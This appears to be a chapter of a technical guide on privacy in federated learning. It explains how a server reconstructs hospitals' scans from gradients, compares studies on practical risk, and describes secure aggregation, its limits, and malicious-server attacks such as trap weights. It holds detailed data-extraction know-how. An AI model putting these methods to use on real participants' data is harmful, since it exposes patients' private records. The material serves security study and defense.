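In federated learning, the company that runs the server already holds the weights, so it has no need to steal them. It also receives an update from each hospital, and it can sometimes use the weights and an update to reconstruct the scans that the update was computed from. An honest-but-curious server can do this with its records of an ordinary round.

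### Reading a scan from one neuron

The calculation is easiest when the network begins with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives the whole scan. For a scan $x$, a neuron computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ before applying its ReLU. The neuron's sensitivity, $c$, is the rate at which the loss changes as $z$ increases. A small increase in the bias raises $z$ by the same amount, and a small increase in one weight raises $z$ by that amount times the corresponding pixel. The gradient for the neuron is therefore

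$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c$$

The server can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient, which cancels the unknown $c$ and leaves exactly $x$. Suppose a scan has two pixels, $x = (2, 5)$, and the sensitivity $c$ is 0.3. The hospital sends a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives (2, 5).

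Hospitals normally compute one gradient for a whole batch of scans. The neuron's gradient is then the sum of the contributions from every scan that switches it on. If a second scan, (4, 1), also switches the neuron on, with a sensitivity of 0.1, the weight gradient becomes (1.0, 1.6) and the bias gradient 0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (2.5, 4), a mixture of three parts of the first scan to one part of the second. If the second scan's sensitivity were −0.1 instead, the division would give (1, 7), which does not lie between the two scans.

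Division therefore recovers a scan only if some neuron responds to that scan and no other in the batch. A neuron responds to inputs on one side of a straight boundary, so it can single out a scan at the outer edge of the batch but never one in the middle of the others. Diana and colleagues used this in 2025 to prove an upper limit on what such attacks can recover. The limit is lowest for data with few measurements per person, such as a table of blood test results.

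### Peeling a batch apart

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, overcame this limit by subtracting each recovered scan's contribution from the gradient. If another neuron responds only to (2, 5), it reveals that scan. The server then runs the scan through its copy of the model to calculate its contribution to the mixed gradient above, which is (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3. Subtracting these leaves (0.4, 0.1) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives the other scan, (4, 1). Each subtraction can leave more neurons with only one unrecovered scan, so the process may continue through the whole batch. Codes that rebuild messages from incomplete transmissions use the same procedure, known as peeling.

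To calculate a scan's contribution, the server also needs the diagnosis that the hospital attached to it. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's sensitivity to one scan in a batch of $B$ is

$$c = \frac{1}{B}\sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,v_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$, $t_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, and $v_k$ is the weight that carries the neuron's output to logit $k$. The server knows everything here except the correct answer. Suppose the batch has two scans, the model gives this one a 70% probability of pneumonia and 30% of being healthy, and the neuron's output weights are −1 and 1. If the diagnosis was pneumonia, the formula gives 0.3, and if it was healthy, −0.7. The bias gradient was 0.3, so the diagnosis was pneumonia. A mixture of several scans would normally match no diagnosis at all, so the same check keeps the server from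 subtracting something false.

The researchers tested peeling on eight public datasets, using a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. For five of those datasets, the table shows the average share of each batch that a passive server recovered.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
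| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (a table of smartphone motion measurements) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The recovered examples are exact copies and include their labels. The target network's weights were random starting values, although the abstract calls it an "honestly trained network". These figures therefore apply to the first round of training and may not hold later.

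Recovery drops sharply in large batches because the process runs out of neurons that respond to a single remaining example. In one batch of 256, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images and then stopped, leaving 195 unrecovered. The images recovered first were unusual, often darker than the rest, so an unusual X-ray may be more exposed than a typical one.

A malicious server can keep the process going by changing the biases before it sends out the model, because a neuron's bias controls how many scans it responds to. Peeling works best if a few neurons respond to one scan, about half respond to two, a sixth to three, and so on. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the biases to approximate this pattern and recovered 98% of ImageNet images in batches of 300, without any data of their own. When they could tune the biases on one batch of similar data, they recovered every record in HARUS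 batches of 512.

Both versions of the attack require a fully connected first layer with ReLUs and an exact gradient from a single FedSGD step. The experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than what most training uses. The researchers left FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work. An ordinary X-ray model begins with a convolutional layer, so the attack is a more immediate threat to hospitals that train on tables of patient records than to those that train on X-rays.

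### Using the zeros

In 2024, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced SPEAR, an attack that does not need any neuron to respond to just one example. For a batch of $b$ examples, a fully connected layer's weight gradient $G$ is the product of two tables:

$$G = CX$$

$C$ has a row for each neuron and a column for each example, and contains the sensitivities. $X$ has one row for each example. However many neurons the layer has, $G$ contains at most $b$ independent rows, much as a language model's logits contain only as many independent lists as it has hidden dimensions. A singular value decomposition splits $G$ into two tables, $L$ and $R$, of the right sizes. But for any invertible matrix $Q$,

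$$G = (LQ)(Q^{-1}R)$$

so the attacker cannot yet tell which pair of tables is the true one. The same ambiguity keeps attackers from recovering a language model's last layer exactly, but here they can resolve it. Each example leaves about half of the neurons off, so about half of the entries in the true $C$ are zero. Almost any wrong choice of $Q$ gives a table with very few zeros.

SPEAR looks for $Q$ one column at a time. It picks $b - 1$ neurons at random, assumes that some example leaves all of them off, and calculates the mixture of $L$'s columns that is zero at each of those neurons. If the assumption is right, about half of the mixture's other entries are also zero. If every example switched on each neuron independently half the time, a random pick would succeed about once in 26,000 tries for a batch of 20, and about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ for a batch of 65.

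*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with an optimization that searches for mixtures with many zeros. With 1,000 neurons in the layer, it reconstructed every test batch of 65 small photographs and 41% of batches of 100, but none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it reconstructed every batch of 150. These are percentages of batches reconstructed almost perfectly, while the peeling results are percentages of individual examples, so the two are not directly comparable.

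The attack also worked on some FedAvg updates. In one test, each update came from a participant that had gone through 150 photographs 15 times in batches of 30, taking 75 steps in total. *SPEAR++* recovered the photographs from 92% of these updates, with good but not perfect quality.

### Why text allows an exact search

A pixel can have many values, but each token in a text comes from a fixed vocabulary, so the server can test the possibilities one at a time. Petrov and colleagues used this in a 2024 attack called DAGER. *SPEAR++* explains that DAGER relies on the low rank of the gradient to rule out pieces of text that the participant cannot have used.

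A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the server can look up in the weights. Suppose the embedding of "cough" is (1, 0, 1), that of "fever" is (0, 1, 1) and that of "rash" is (1, 1, 0). If a hospital trains on a note containing only "cough" and "fever", each row of the weight gradient for the layer that reads the embeddings is a mixture of those two words' embeddings, such as 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 5). In every such row, the third number is the sum of the first two. The embeddings of "cough" and "fever" fit this pattern, but that of "rash" does not, since 1 + 1 is not 0. The server can therefore rule out "rash" without knowing any of the sensitivities.

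With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 100,000 quick checks, whereas there are 100,000²⁰ possible 20-token texts. The server learns from these checks which tokens appeared, and then has to put them in order by testing longer pieces of text.

The test stops working when a batch contains more distinct tokens than the embedding has dimensions. The mixtures can then fill the whole space, so the test can't rule out any token. Du and colleagues note that GPT-3's training used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, far more than any embedding could separate. They also note that most experiments on text concern classification, while participants are more likely to train models that generate text. Success is also harder to judge with text than with images, because one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence.

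### Searching for a scan that fits

If a network begins with a convolutional layer, as most image networks do, the server cannot read a whole scan from one neuron. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han proposed a search that does not depend on the design of the first layer:

1. The server starts with an image of random noise and a guessed label.
2. It runs them through its copy of the model and calculates the gradient they would produce.
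3. It measures how far this gradient is from the one the hospital sent.
4. It adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce the distance, then repeats the process thousands of times.

The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If $g$ is the hospital's gradient, the server looks for

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \right\rVert^2$$

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2020 that the server can determine the label of a single scan from its gradient instead of guessing it. The gradient for each bias in the last layer is the probability the model gives to the corresponding answer, minus 1 if that answer is correct. Suppose the model gives 67% to pneumonia, 24% to a tumor and 9% to a healthy lung, and the patient has a tumor. The three gradients are then 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, and the server can tell that the label is "tumor" because only that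 gradient is negative.

Geiping and colleagues changed the objective in 2020 to

$$\min_{x'} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x', y),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y)\rVert\, \lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The fraction compares the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favors smooth images, which are more likely than speckled ones to be real pictures.

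These searches often end with a noisy image. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that this usually happens because the search stops too early, not because several images produce nearly the same gradient, as many researchers had assumed. In their test on single small images, an older attack ended at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. When they added random noise to the true images, the distance stayed below 0.1, so the attack had missed much better answers. Restarting the search did not help. The researchers traced the failure to the size of each adjustment, because only very small adjustments reliably bring the image closer to the original, and the safe size keeps changing.

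Their own attack, FedLeak, changes the search in two ways. It matches only half of the gradient's entries, those that are largest in the gradient of its current guess. It also calculates each adjustment at two nearby points and blends the results, which makes the search less likely to overshoot. A full run took about 20 minutes on a desktop GPU.

### Images from a generator

Some attackers narrow the search with an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. They adjust those numbers instead of the pixels until the picture's gradient matches the hospital's. This leaves far fewer numbers to find, and the result always looks plausible.

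However, an attack can produce a convincing image without recovering a training example. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the real gradient with random noise and still got convincing pictures, as long as they supplied the correct label. The generator was producing a typical member of the category, not the participant's image. When they used a generator trained on ImageNet to attack images from CIFAR-100, the results did not show the right kind of object. With chest X-rays, such an attack might produce a realistic image of pneumonia that is not any real patient's X-ray.

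Attackers can also adjust the generator's own weights so that it can reproduce individual pixels. Guo and colleagues found that this worked only on networks with the sigmoid activation function, which few current models use. A third method trains a network to convert gradients directly into images, but it needs a separate dataset similar to the participant's.

Guo and colleagues also attacked image models that participants adapt with LoRA, where the server receives gradients only for the small added tables. They recovered low-resolution images fairly well but failed on ImageNet-sized images, and smaller pretrained models leaked less. With text, LoRA weakens the check for possible tokens described above, because a LoRA table of rank 8 supplies only eight mixtures of embeddings, too few to identify the tokens in a long text.

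### The dispute over practical risk

At the 2025 USENIX Security conference, two teams reached nearly opposite conclusions about passive attacks on images. Du and colleagues called the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Fan and colleagues concluded that participants' data remain exposed even under realistic conditions.

Fan and colleagues measured the damage mainly with PSNR, which rises as the error in each pixel falls. A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the range from black to white, and a PSNR of 10 to about 32%. Du and colleagues mainly used LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network detects in two images and is 0 when the images are identical.

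| | Du and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main attacks | Existing ones | FedLeak, their own |
| Local steps | 1 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Batch size | 1 to 100 with one step; 4 or 8 in the tests of several steps | 16 to 64 with one step; 16 in the tests of several steps |
| Training stage | Throughout 100 rounds | At the start and every 2,000 rounds up to 10,000 |
| Compression | 2 bits per number in the best result | 32, 16, 8, 4 or 1 bits per number |
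| An attack fails if | LPIPS is above 0.1 | PSNR is below 10 |

The teams agree about the older attacks. On batches of 16 small photographs, Fan and colleagues measured a PSNR of 9.9 to 11.3 for three of these attacks, compared with 23.1 for FedLeak. Du and colleagues were therefore right about the methods they tested, but they judged the whole class of attacks too soon.

Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well only for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. FedLeak, however, reached a PSNR of 22.2 on batches of 64 photographs of skin lesions, each 224 by 224 pixels.

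This is consistent with Du and colleagues' proof that a batch with more pixel values than the model has weights shares its gradient with at least one other batch. A batch of 64 such color images has about 9.6 million pixel values, and the network Fan and colleagues attacked has roughly 5 million weights, so the gradient alone could not determine the images. But FedLeak also favors smooth pictures, which can be enough for a close approximation.

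Two studies found that attacks reconstruct images less accurately after more local steps. With batches of four small photographs, Du and colleagues saw the LPIPS of one attack rise from 0.02 after one step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. When Fan and colleagues attacked images of lung and colon tissue, FedLeak's PSNR fell from 18.4 after one step to 13.6 after twelve. They still rated the risk after twelve steps as medium, their label for a PSNR between 10 and 15. Separately, three volunteers judged that about 20% of the reconstructions showed much the same content as the originals. Fan and colleagues reported an LPIPS of 0.34, which Du and colleagues would count as a complete failure of the attack if both teams calculated it in the same way.

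Part of the dispute is over what counts as a privacy breach. A reconstruction can resemble the original image and still reveal little that matters. Du and colleagues showed reconstructed clocks with recognizable outlines but the wrong time, and pictures in which numbers and text had disappeared. By analogy, a blurred X-ray might be recognizable as a chest scan without revealing the tumor or the patient's identity.

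Protection also depends on the size of the steps, not just their number. Fan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, so the weights probably moved little in twelve steps, and the update stayed close to a single gradient over a larger batch. Larger steps would combine gradients computed at weights that differ more.

In *NL-SME*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for that situation. An earlier method chose one set of weights on the line between the start and end of local training and matched the gradient there. Their method uses the average gradient at two sets of weights and lets both move off the line. On CIFAR-100, it raised the PSNR by 4.65, so the average squared error fell to about a third. They assumed the server already knew the labels.

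Guo and colleagues found that FedAvg alone resisted the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues, even when the server knew the hospital's training settings. This supports what Du and colleagues say about older attacks, but Guo and colleagues did not test FedLeak. *SPEAR++* reports the strongest result against FedAvg, with 75 steps, but that result applies to a wide, fully connected network and 150 images.

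None of these experiments used nearly as many local steps as the hospitals' original plan, in which A takes 600 steps before it sends an update and C, the smallest hospital, takes 100. But Fan and colleagues reviewed current practice and found that the most common choices were a single local step or a single pass through the data between updates. If C sent a gradient after every batch of 50, it would be in the range where several attacks work well.

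Studies conflict most clearly on whether the attacks still work late in training. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds and concluded that the attacks work "exclusively" in the early stages. For one network, the PSNR stayed below 10 after about 15 rounds. According to Guo and colleagues, this is probably because a well-trained model produces similar gradients for different images, which makes the images hard to tell apart. Fan and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Starting from pretrained instead of random weights lowered FedLeak's PSNR from 19.6 to 17.7 on batches of 32 tissue images, and they saw little further change after the first several rounds. This contradicts the claim that only early rounds are dangerous, but it does not show that late training is equally risky in general, because the teams used different attacks and data.

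### Compressing the update

Many federated systems compress updates to save bandwidth, which also makes it harder to recover the data. Quantization, one form of compression, rounds each number to one of a few values. Suppose 2 bits allow only 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The weight gradient (0.6, 1.5) from the first example becomes (0.5, 1.5), and the bias gradient of 0.3 becomes 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then gives (1, 3) instead of (2, 5).

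Du and colleagues found that 2-bit quantization stopped the attacks on a CIFAR-100 model while lowering its accuracy by no more than 5%. Fan and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy. With one local step, quantization was the only defense they tested that pushed FedLeak's PSNR below 10, but it cut the model's accuracy from about 90% to 10%, worse than guessing among the five types of tissue. With twelve steps, defenses could hold the PSNR to 10 while keeping accuracy at about 50%.

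These results may not contradict each other, because Fan and colleagues tested 4 bits and 1 bit but not 2, and Du and colleagues did not test FedLeak. Testing FedLeak against 2-bit updates on the same medical images would settle much of the disagreement. Until then, hospitals have evidence that 2-bit compression stops older attacks with little downside, but not that it stops the best one.

Sparsification, another common method, sends only some of the gradient's entries, usually the largest, and treats the rest as zero. Du and colleagues found that most forms of compression and perturbation they tried, including adding random noise, could stop the older attacks with acceptable drawbacks. But Fan and colleagues showed that the largest entries are also the most useful to an attacker. The FedLeak attack did about as well with only the top 20% as with the complete gradient, while the bottom 20%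 revealed very little. A hospital that sends only the largest entries may therefore save bandwidth without gaining much privacy.

Clipping, which shrinks a large gradient without changing its direction, had almost no effect on the attacks Du and colleagues tested. The two-pixel example shows why. Halving the gradient gives (0.3, 0.75) and 0.15, and dividing the first by the second still gives (2, 5).

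## Adding up updates so that the server sees only the sum

Gradient inversion usually starts from one hospital's update, but the company running the server needs only the sum of the updates to change the joint model. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server this sum and hides the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known version. It was designed for training across mobile phones, but the three hospitals could use it too.

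### Masks that cancel

Suppose the updates from hospitals A, B and C for one weight are 5, 7 and 9. Each hospital has already multiplied its update by its number of scans, so the server can divide the sum by the total number of scans to get the weighted average. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 4, A and C on 10, and B and C on 3.

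| Hospital | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 4 + 10 | 19 |
| B | 7 | − 4 + 3 | 6 |
| C | 9 | − 10 − 3 | −4 |

The three numbers the server receives add up to 21, the same as 5 + 7 + 9, because every mask is added once and subtracted once.

Small masks like these would still leak some information about each update. If the company knew that masks ran from 0 to 10 and A sent 29, it could work out that A's update was at least 9. The protocol avoids this by counting in a circle, like a clock. On a circle of 100 numbers, masks can be anything from 0 to 99 and −4 becomes 96. The server adds 19, 6 and 96 to get 121, which is 21 on the circle. Whatever A's update is, its masked version is now equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99.

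This arithmetic needs whole numbers, so each hospital scales and rounds its update first. An entry of 0.4137 might become 41. The circle must also be larger than the largest possible sum. If 1,024 participants each start with 16-bit numbers, every masked entry takes 26 bits.

### Seeds, dropouts and late arrivals

An update can have millions of entries, and each entry needs its own masks. Two hospitals can avoid exchanging all these masks by agreeing on a short seed, which each feeds into the same generator of random-looking numbers to produce identical masks.

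A and B agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which works even though the server relays all their messages. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. A picks the secret key 8 and publishes the remainder when $5^8$ is divided by 23, which is 16. B picks 3 and publishes the remainder of $5^3$, which is 10. A then computes the remainder of $10^8$, B computes the remainder of $16^3$, and both get 2. The real protocol uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work back from the published values to the keys.

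If B's connection fails before it sends anything, the company receives only 19 and −4. These add up to 15 instead of 14, because B is not there to cancel the masks 4 and 3. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its secret key into shares at the start, keeps one and gives the others to the other hospitals. Suppose the key is 12 and any two shares should be enough to rebuild it. The hospital draws a random straight line that passes through 12 at position 0, such as $12 + 5x$, and uses its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27, as the shares. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a single share is consistent with every possible key. After B drops out, A and C send the company their shares of B's key. The company rebuilds the key, recalculates the two masks and corrects the sum to 15 − 4 + 3 = 14.

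But B might only have been slow. If its 6 arrived after the company had rebuilt the masks, the company could calculate 6 + 4 − 3 = 7, which is B's update. Each hospital therefore also adds a private mask generated from its own seed, and splits that seed into shares too. Suppose B's private mask is 20, so it sends 26. The company can ask for shares of B's private seed or of B's key, but honest participants never hand over both. If the 26 arrives in time, the company asks for shares of the seed and removes the 20. If not, it asks for shares of the key, and the private mask still hides B's update even if the 26 arrives later.

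A malicious server could still tell A that B had dropped out while telling C that B had not. The stronger version of the protocol therefore makes participants sign the list of participants who remain and check one another's signatures.

Hospitals may not need all of this. *FederBoost* (2020), a system for training decision trees jointly, uses a much simpler protocol because it assumes that its participants, which are large organizations, will not drop out. If one of the three hospitals did drop out, the hospitals could restart the round.

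### What it costs

With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit entries, each participant sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would send without protection. Most of the extra data comes from widening the entries to 26 bits, not from keys and shares. With 16,384 participants and 16.8 million entries, the factor is 1.98.

Bonawitz and colleagues also timed the version for an honest-but-curious server on updates of 100,000 entries. Each participant needed 0.8 seconds of computing in a group of 500 and 1.7 seconds in a group of 1,000. The server's time depended heavily on how many participants dropped out.

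| Participants | Server time, no dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.9 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

When a participant drops out, the server must regenerate the masks that participant shared with everyone who remains. If 100 out of 1,000 participants drop out, the server must regenerate 100 × 900 = 90,000 masks. With three hospitals, the computation is negligible.

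A 2020 improvement reduces this work by having each participant share masks with only a few others. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) explains that the number of these neighbors grows with the logarithm of the group size.

### Sending one message and leaving

Phones must wait for one another, which is a harder problem than computing time. If 10 phones check in per second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the earliest may have left by then. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, use this example to argue for protocols in which each participant sends only one message.

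Flamingo, a protocol from 2023, achieves this with a committee that helps the server remove the masks, and it reuses one setup for many rounds. But it has to fix in advance who will take part in each round, and many of those participants must then be online. Willow, which Google researchers designed, lets anyone join at any time. Each participant encrypts its update with a fresh key, then encrypts the key so that only the committee can decrypt it. If encryption meant adding the key to the update, A, B and C might add keys of 30, 12 and 50 to updates of 5, 7 and 9, and send 35, 19 and 59. The server adds these to get 113. It can also add up the encrypted keys without decrypting them, and the committee decrypts only their total, 92. The server subtracts 92 from 113 to get 21, the sum of the updates.

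The keys are short however long the update is, so the committee's work does not grow with the size of the model. For an update of 100,000 entries, each participant uploads less than 500 kilobytes, and the server computes for about 0.4 seconds per participant. The protocol tolerates dishonest committee members as long as they make up less than half of the committee.

Sending encrypted keys makes a new attack possible. After A and B have sent theirs, a fourth participant working with the server could submit the negative of their encrypted sum, −42, without knowing the number. Once C had joined, the committee would decrypt 30 + 12 − 42 + 50 = 50, which is C's key. Willow therefore requires each participant to prove that it knows the key it sends. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that these proofs must meet a stricter condition than Willow's security argument had required,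 and fixed the problem. It also made it easier for the committee to check that the server has added everything correctly. With 8 million participants, the committee checks a proof of under 60 kilobytes in less than a second.

*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) describes another one-message protocol and reports that server time stayed under one second even as the number of participants grew. According to *DisAgg*, OPA still requires substantial computation from both the server and the participants. *DisAgg* instead has a small committee of participants add up the updates.

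### Who runs it

According to Gascón and Raykova's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but its use was limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. In May 2026, they announced a one-message protocol for measuring how well Android's on-device safety features work. It runs inside protected hardware, and even if attackers break into that hardware, they find only encrypted contributions.

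Google has moved away from secure aggregation for training models. Its older system used the 2017 protocol and later Willow to limit what the server could learn from phones' gradients, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. In the new system, which trains models for the Android keyboard, phones upload encrypted training data, and the training runs on protected hardware. The change lets Google train larger models, and phones no longer have to work in sync.

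Some of Google's earlier projects never had secure aggregation. In its federated analytics, which collects statistics from phones, the server sometimes received readable messages and deleted them right after adding them up, according to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. Users could not inspect how Google added them up. Hospitals can use secure aggregation through Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning.

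### What an honest sum reveals

The masks protect individual updates. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports a membership inference test on single updates from models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. When the attacker judged that a photograph had been in the training data, it was right about 60 to 70% of the time with ordinary updates and about 50% of the time with masked ones, which is no better than chance.

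But a curious server can still try to reconstruct scans from the sum. If each of three hospitals computes one gradient on 50 scans, the combined gradient is the same as one hospital would compute on all 150. The server therefore has to attack a batch of 150 instead of 50. *SPEAR++* could reconstruct a batch of that size for small photographs when the network began with a wide, fully connected layer. The company would not know which hospital a recovered scan came from, but the scan might still identify the patient. With a thousand phones instead of three hospitals, the batch would be far too large for any of the attacks described so far.

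Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested larger groups in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. They gave an honest-but-curious server the sum from one round and two candidate updates, and the server had to tell which one a participant had really sent. The models had a single layer, with 210 weights for a set of records about adults and 7,850 for handwritten digits. With 60 to 90 participants in the sum, the server could keep both kinds of error to about 0.5% on the records, and did even better on the digits. Increasing the group from 60 to 90 gave participants little extra protection.

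The other participants' updates act as noise that hides the one under attack, but the noise grows slowly while every weight gives the server another clue. Suppose each weight's update varies by about 1 from one participant to the next. The sum of 59 other updates then varies by about √59, or 7.7, which easily hides a difference of 2 in one weight. Across 210 weights, however, differences of 2 add up to a distance of 2 × √210, or 29, which is almost four times the noise. For $d$ weights and $n$ other participants, Ngo and colleagues estimate that the ratio $\Delta$ for the easiest pair of updates to tell apart is at least

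$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

At a ratio of 1, the server would be wrong about 31% of the time. Reaching that ratio would require four times as many other participants as weights, but real models have far more weights than participants.

This is strong evidence that a large group does not guarantee privacy by itself, but the title overstates what the server achieved. The server distinguished between two complete updates that it already had, and the researchers had chosen, from a large sample, the pair that was easiest to tell apart. Finding out whether one patient's scan contributed to an update is much harder, because a single scan changes the update only slightly. However, the server saw only one round, and later rounds would give it more information.

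The server can expose a participant's update by comparing rounds. If the sum is 21 with all three hospitals and 12 without C, and the updates have hardly changed in between, C's update must be about 9. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a way to do this for a single property, such as whether a participant's data include a certain record. The server scores updates for the property with a linear detector, so the score of a sum is the sum of the participants' scores. If the scores are 0.1 for A and B together, 1.1 for A and C, and 1.2 for B and C, then A must score 0, B 0.1 and C 1.1.

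The server needs different combinations of participants to solve such equations. Phones provide many combinations because different phones take part in each round. Three hospitals that take part in every round provide only one. This is another reason for them to restart a round when one hospital is missing instead of continuing with two.

The finished result can also reveal who contributed to it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) applies secure aggregation to a joint analysis of donors' immune cells. The published patterns tend to fit the donors whose data went into them better than they fit other people, so an attacker can use the fit to test whether someone's data was included. Secure aggregation masks the messages but does not prevent this test. Ngo and colleagues conclude that participants need further protection, such as noise added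 to their updates.

### Collusion and fake participants

A and B can still pool their updates to work out C's, as they could with an ordinary average. Neither masks nor any other method of computing a sum can prevent this.

If the threshold for rebuilding secrets is too low, a malicious server and a few participants might collect enough shares to remove all of a victim's masks. Bonawitz and colleagues require shares from more than half of the participants if the server acts alone, and from more than two-thirds if it may have accomplices. With 1,000 participants, the higher threshold is 667. The protocol then tolerates 333 accomplices, and any sum the server learns includes updates from at least 334 other participants. The round fails if more than 333 participants drop out.

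These guarantees give little protection if the server can invent participants. A company that simulated both B and C would know every mask they shared with A, and could also subtract their invented updates from the sum to find A's. To prevent this, the 2017 protocol needs a trusted register that ties each key to a real participant. Three hospitals can easily check one another's keys, but checking millions of phones is much harder. Willow requires no such register for people who contribute data. Its committee checks that the server counts each contribution once, but does not check that a real person sent it. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest adding noise to limit what the server can learn this way.

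A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different participants. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that this works however many participants there are.

### Poisoned updates

Hiding individual updates also protects a participant who wants to spoil the model or plant a hidden flaw in it. If C sent 39 instead of 9, a company that saw the separate updates would notice 39 beside 5 and 7. With secure aggregation, it sees only the sum, 51. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no data of its own to test the resulting model on.

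Bonawitz and colleagues expected to catch obviously wrong sums and repeat the round with other participants, but acknowledged that a participant who merely doubled its update might not be caught. In 2017, proving that even one input was within the allowed range would have required more resources than the entire protocol. Newer protocols such as Acorn can check inputs, and Bell-Clark and colleagues believe the same techniques would work with Willow. A range check still lets through a harmful update of normal size.

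The hospitals could test each new joint model on scans they had set aside. That might show that something was wrong, but not which hospital was responsible. To find out, the company could repeat the round without C and get 12, but subtracting 12 from 51 would give it C's exact update. Leaving out A or B would reveal an honest hospital's update in the same way.

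## Servers that alter the model to expose one participant's data

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update, but the company running the server still chooses the weights that the hospitals train on. A neuron's weights and bias determine which scans it responds to, so a malicious company can set them to make particular scans easy to read from the gradient. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* that participants should treat every model they receive as untrusted. They point out that a company could adopt federated learning to comply with privacy law and still collect its users' data this way. An intruder who briefly controlled the server could do the same.

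### Neurons that respond to one scan

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives an exact copy of a scan if the neuron responded to that scan alone. With random weights, this seldom happens in a large batch. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) made such isolated responses common with what they call trap weights. The server makes a random half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive but smaller in magnitude. Two random halves of a scan's pixels are usually about equally bright, so the negative weights normally outweigh the positive ones and the neuron stays off. Each neuron splits the pixels differently, so different neurons respond to different scans.

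In a test with 1,000 neurons and 100 ImageNet photographs, trap weights raised the share of active neurons that responded to exactly one photograph from 4.4% to 51.4%. The server recovered 45.7% of the photographs exactly, compared with 21.8% when it used random weights. It recovered 65% of 100 film reviews, but only about 26% of 200.

The attack needs a fully connected layer with ReLUs. If convolutional layers come first, the server can set them to pass the image through unchanged. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ARES* that this works only if no pixel value is negative. Developers usually rescale images so that the average value is zero, and the ReLUs then erase about half of the image.

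Trap weights also cannot isolate a record in the middle of the batch. They can reach only the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every record. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, calculated how many corners to expect. For $n$ records with $d$ measurements each, spread evenly through a ball, the number grows no faster than

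$$n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$$

With two measurements per patient, the exponent is 1/3, so a batch with eight times as many patients has only about twice as many corners. For a scan with thousands of pixels, the exponent is almost 1, so the limit gives hardly any protection.

### Sorting scans into bins

A server can recover the records in the middle by comparing two neurons. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) inserts an extra layer in which every neuron measures the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but switches on at a different threshold, so that each pair of neighboring thresholds forms a bin.

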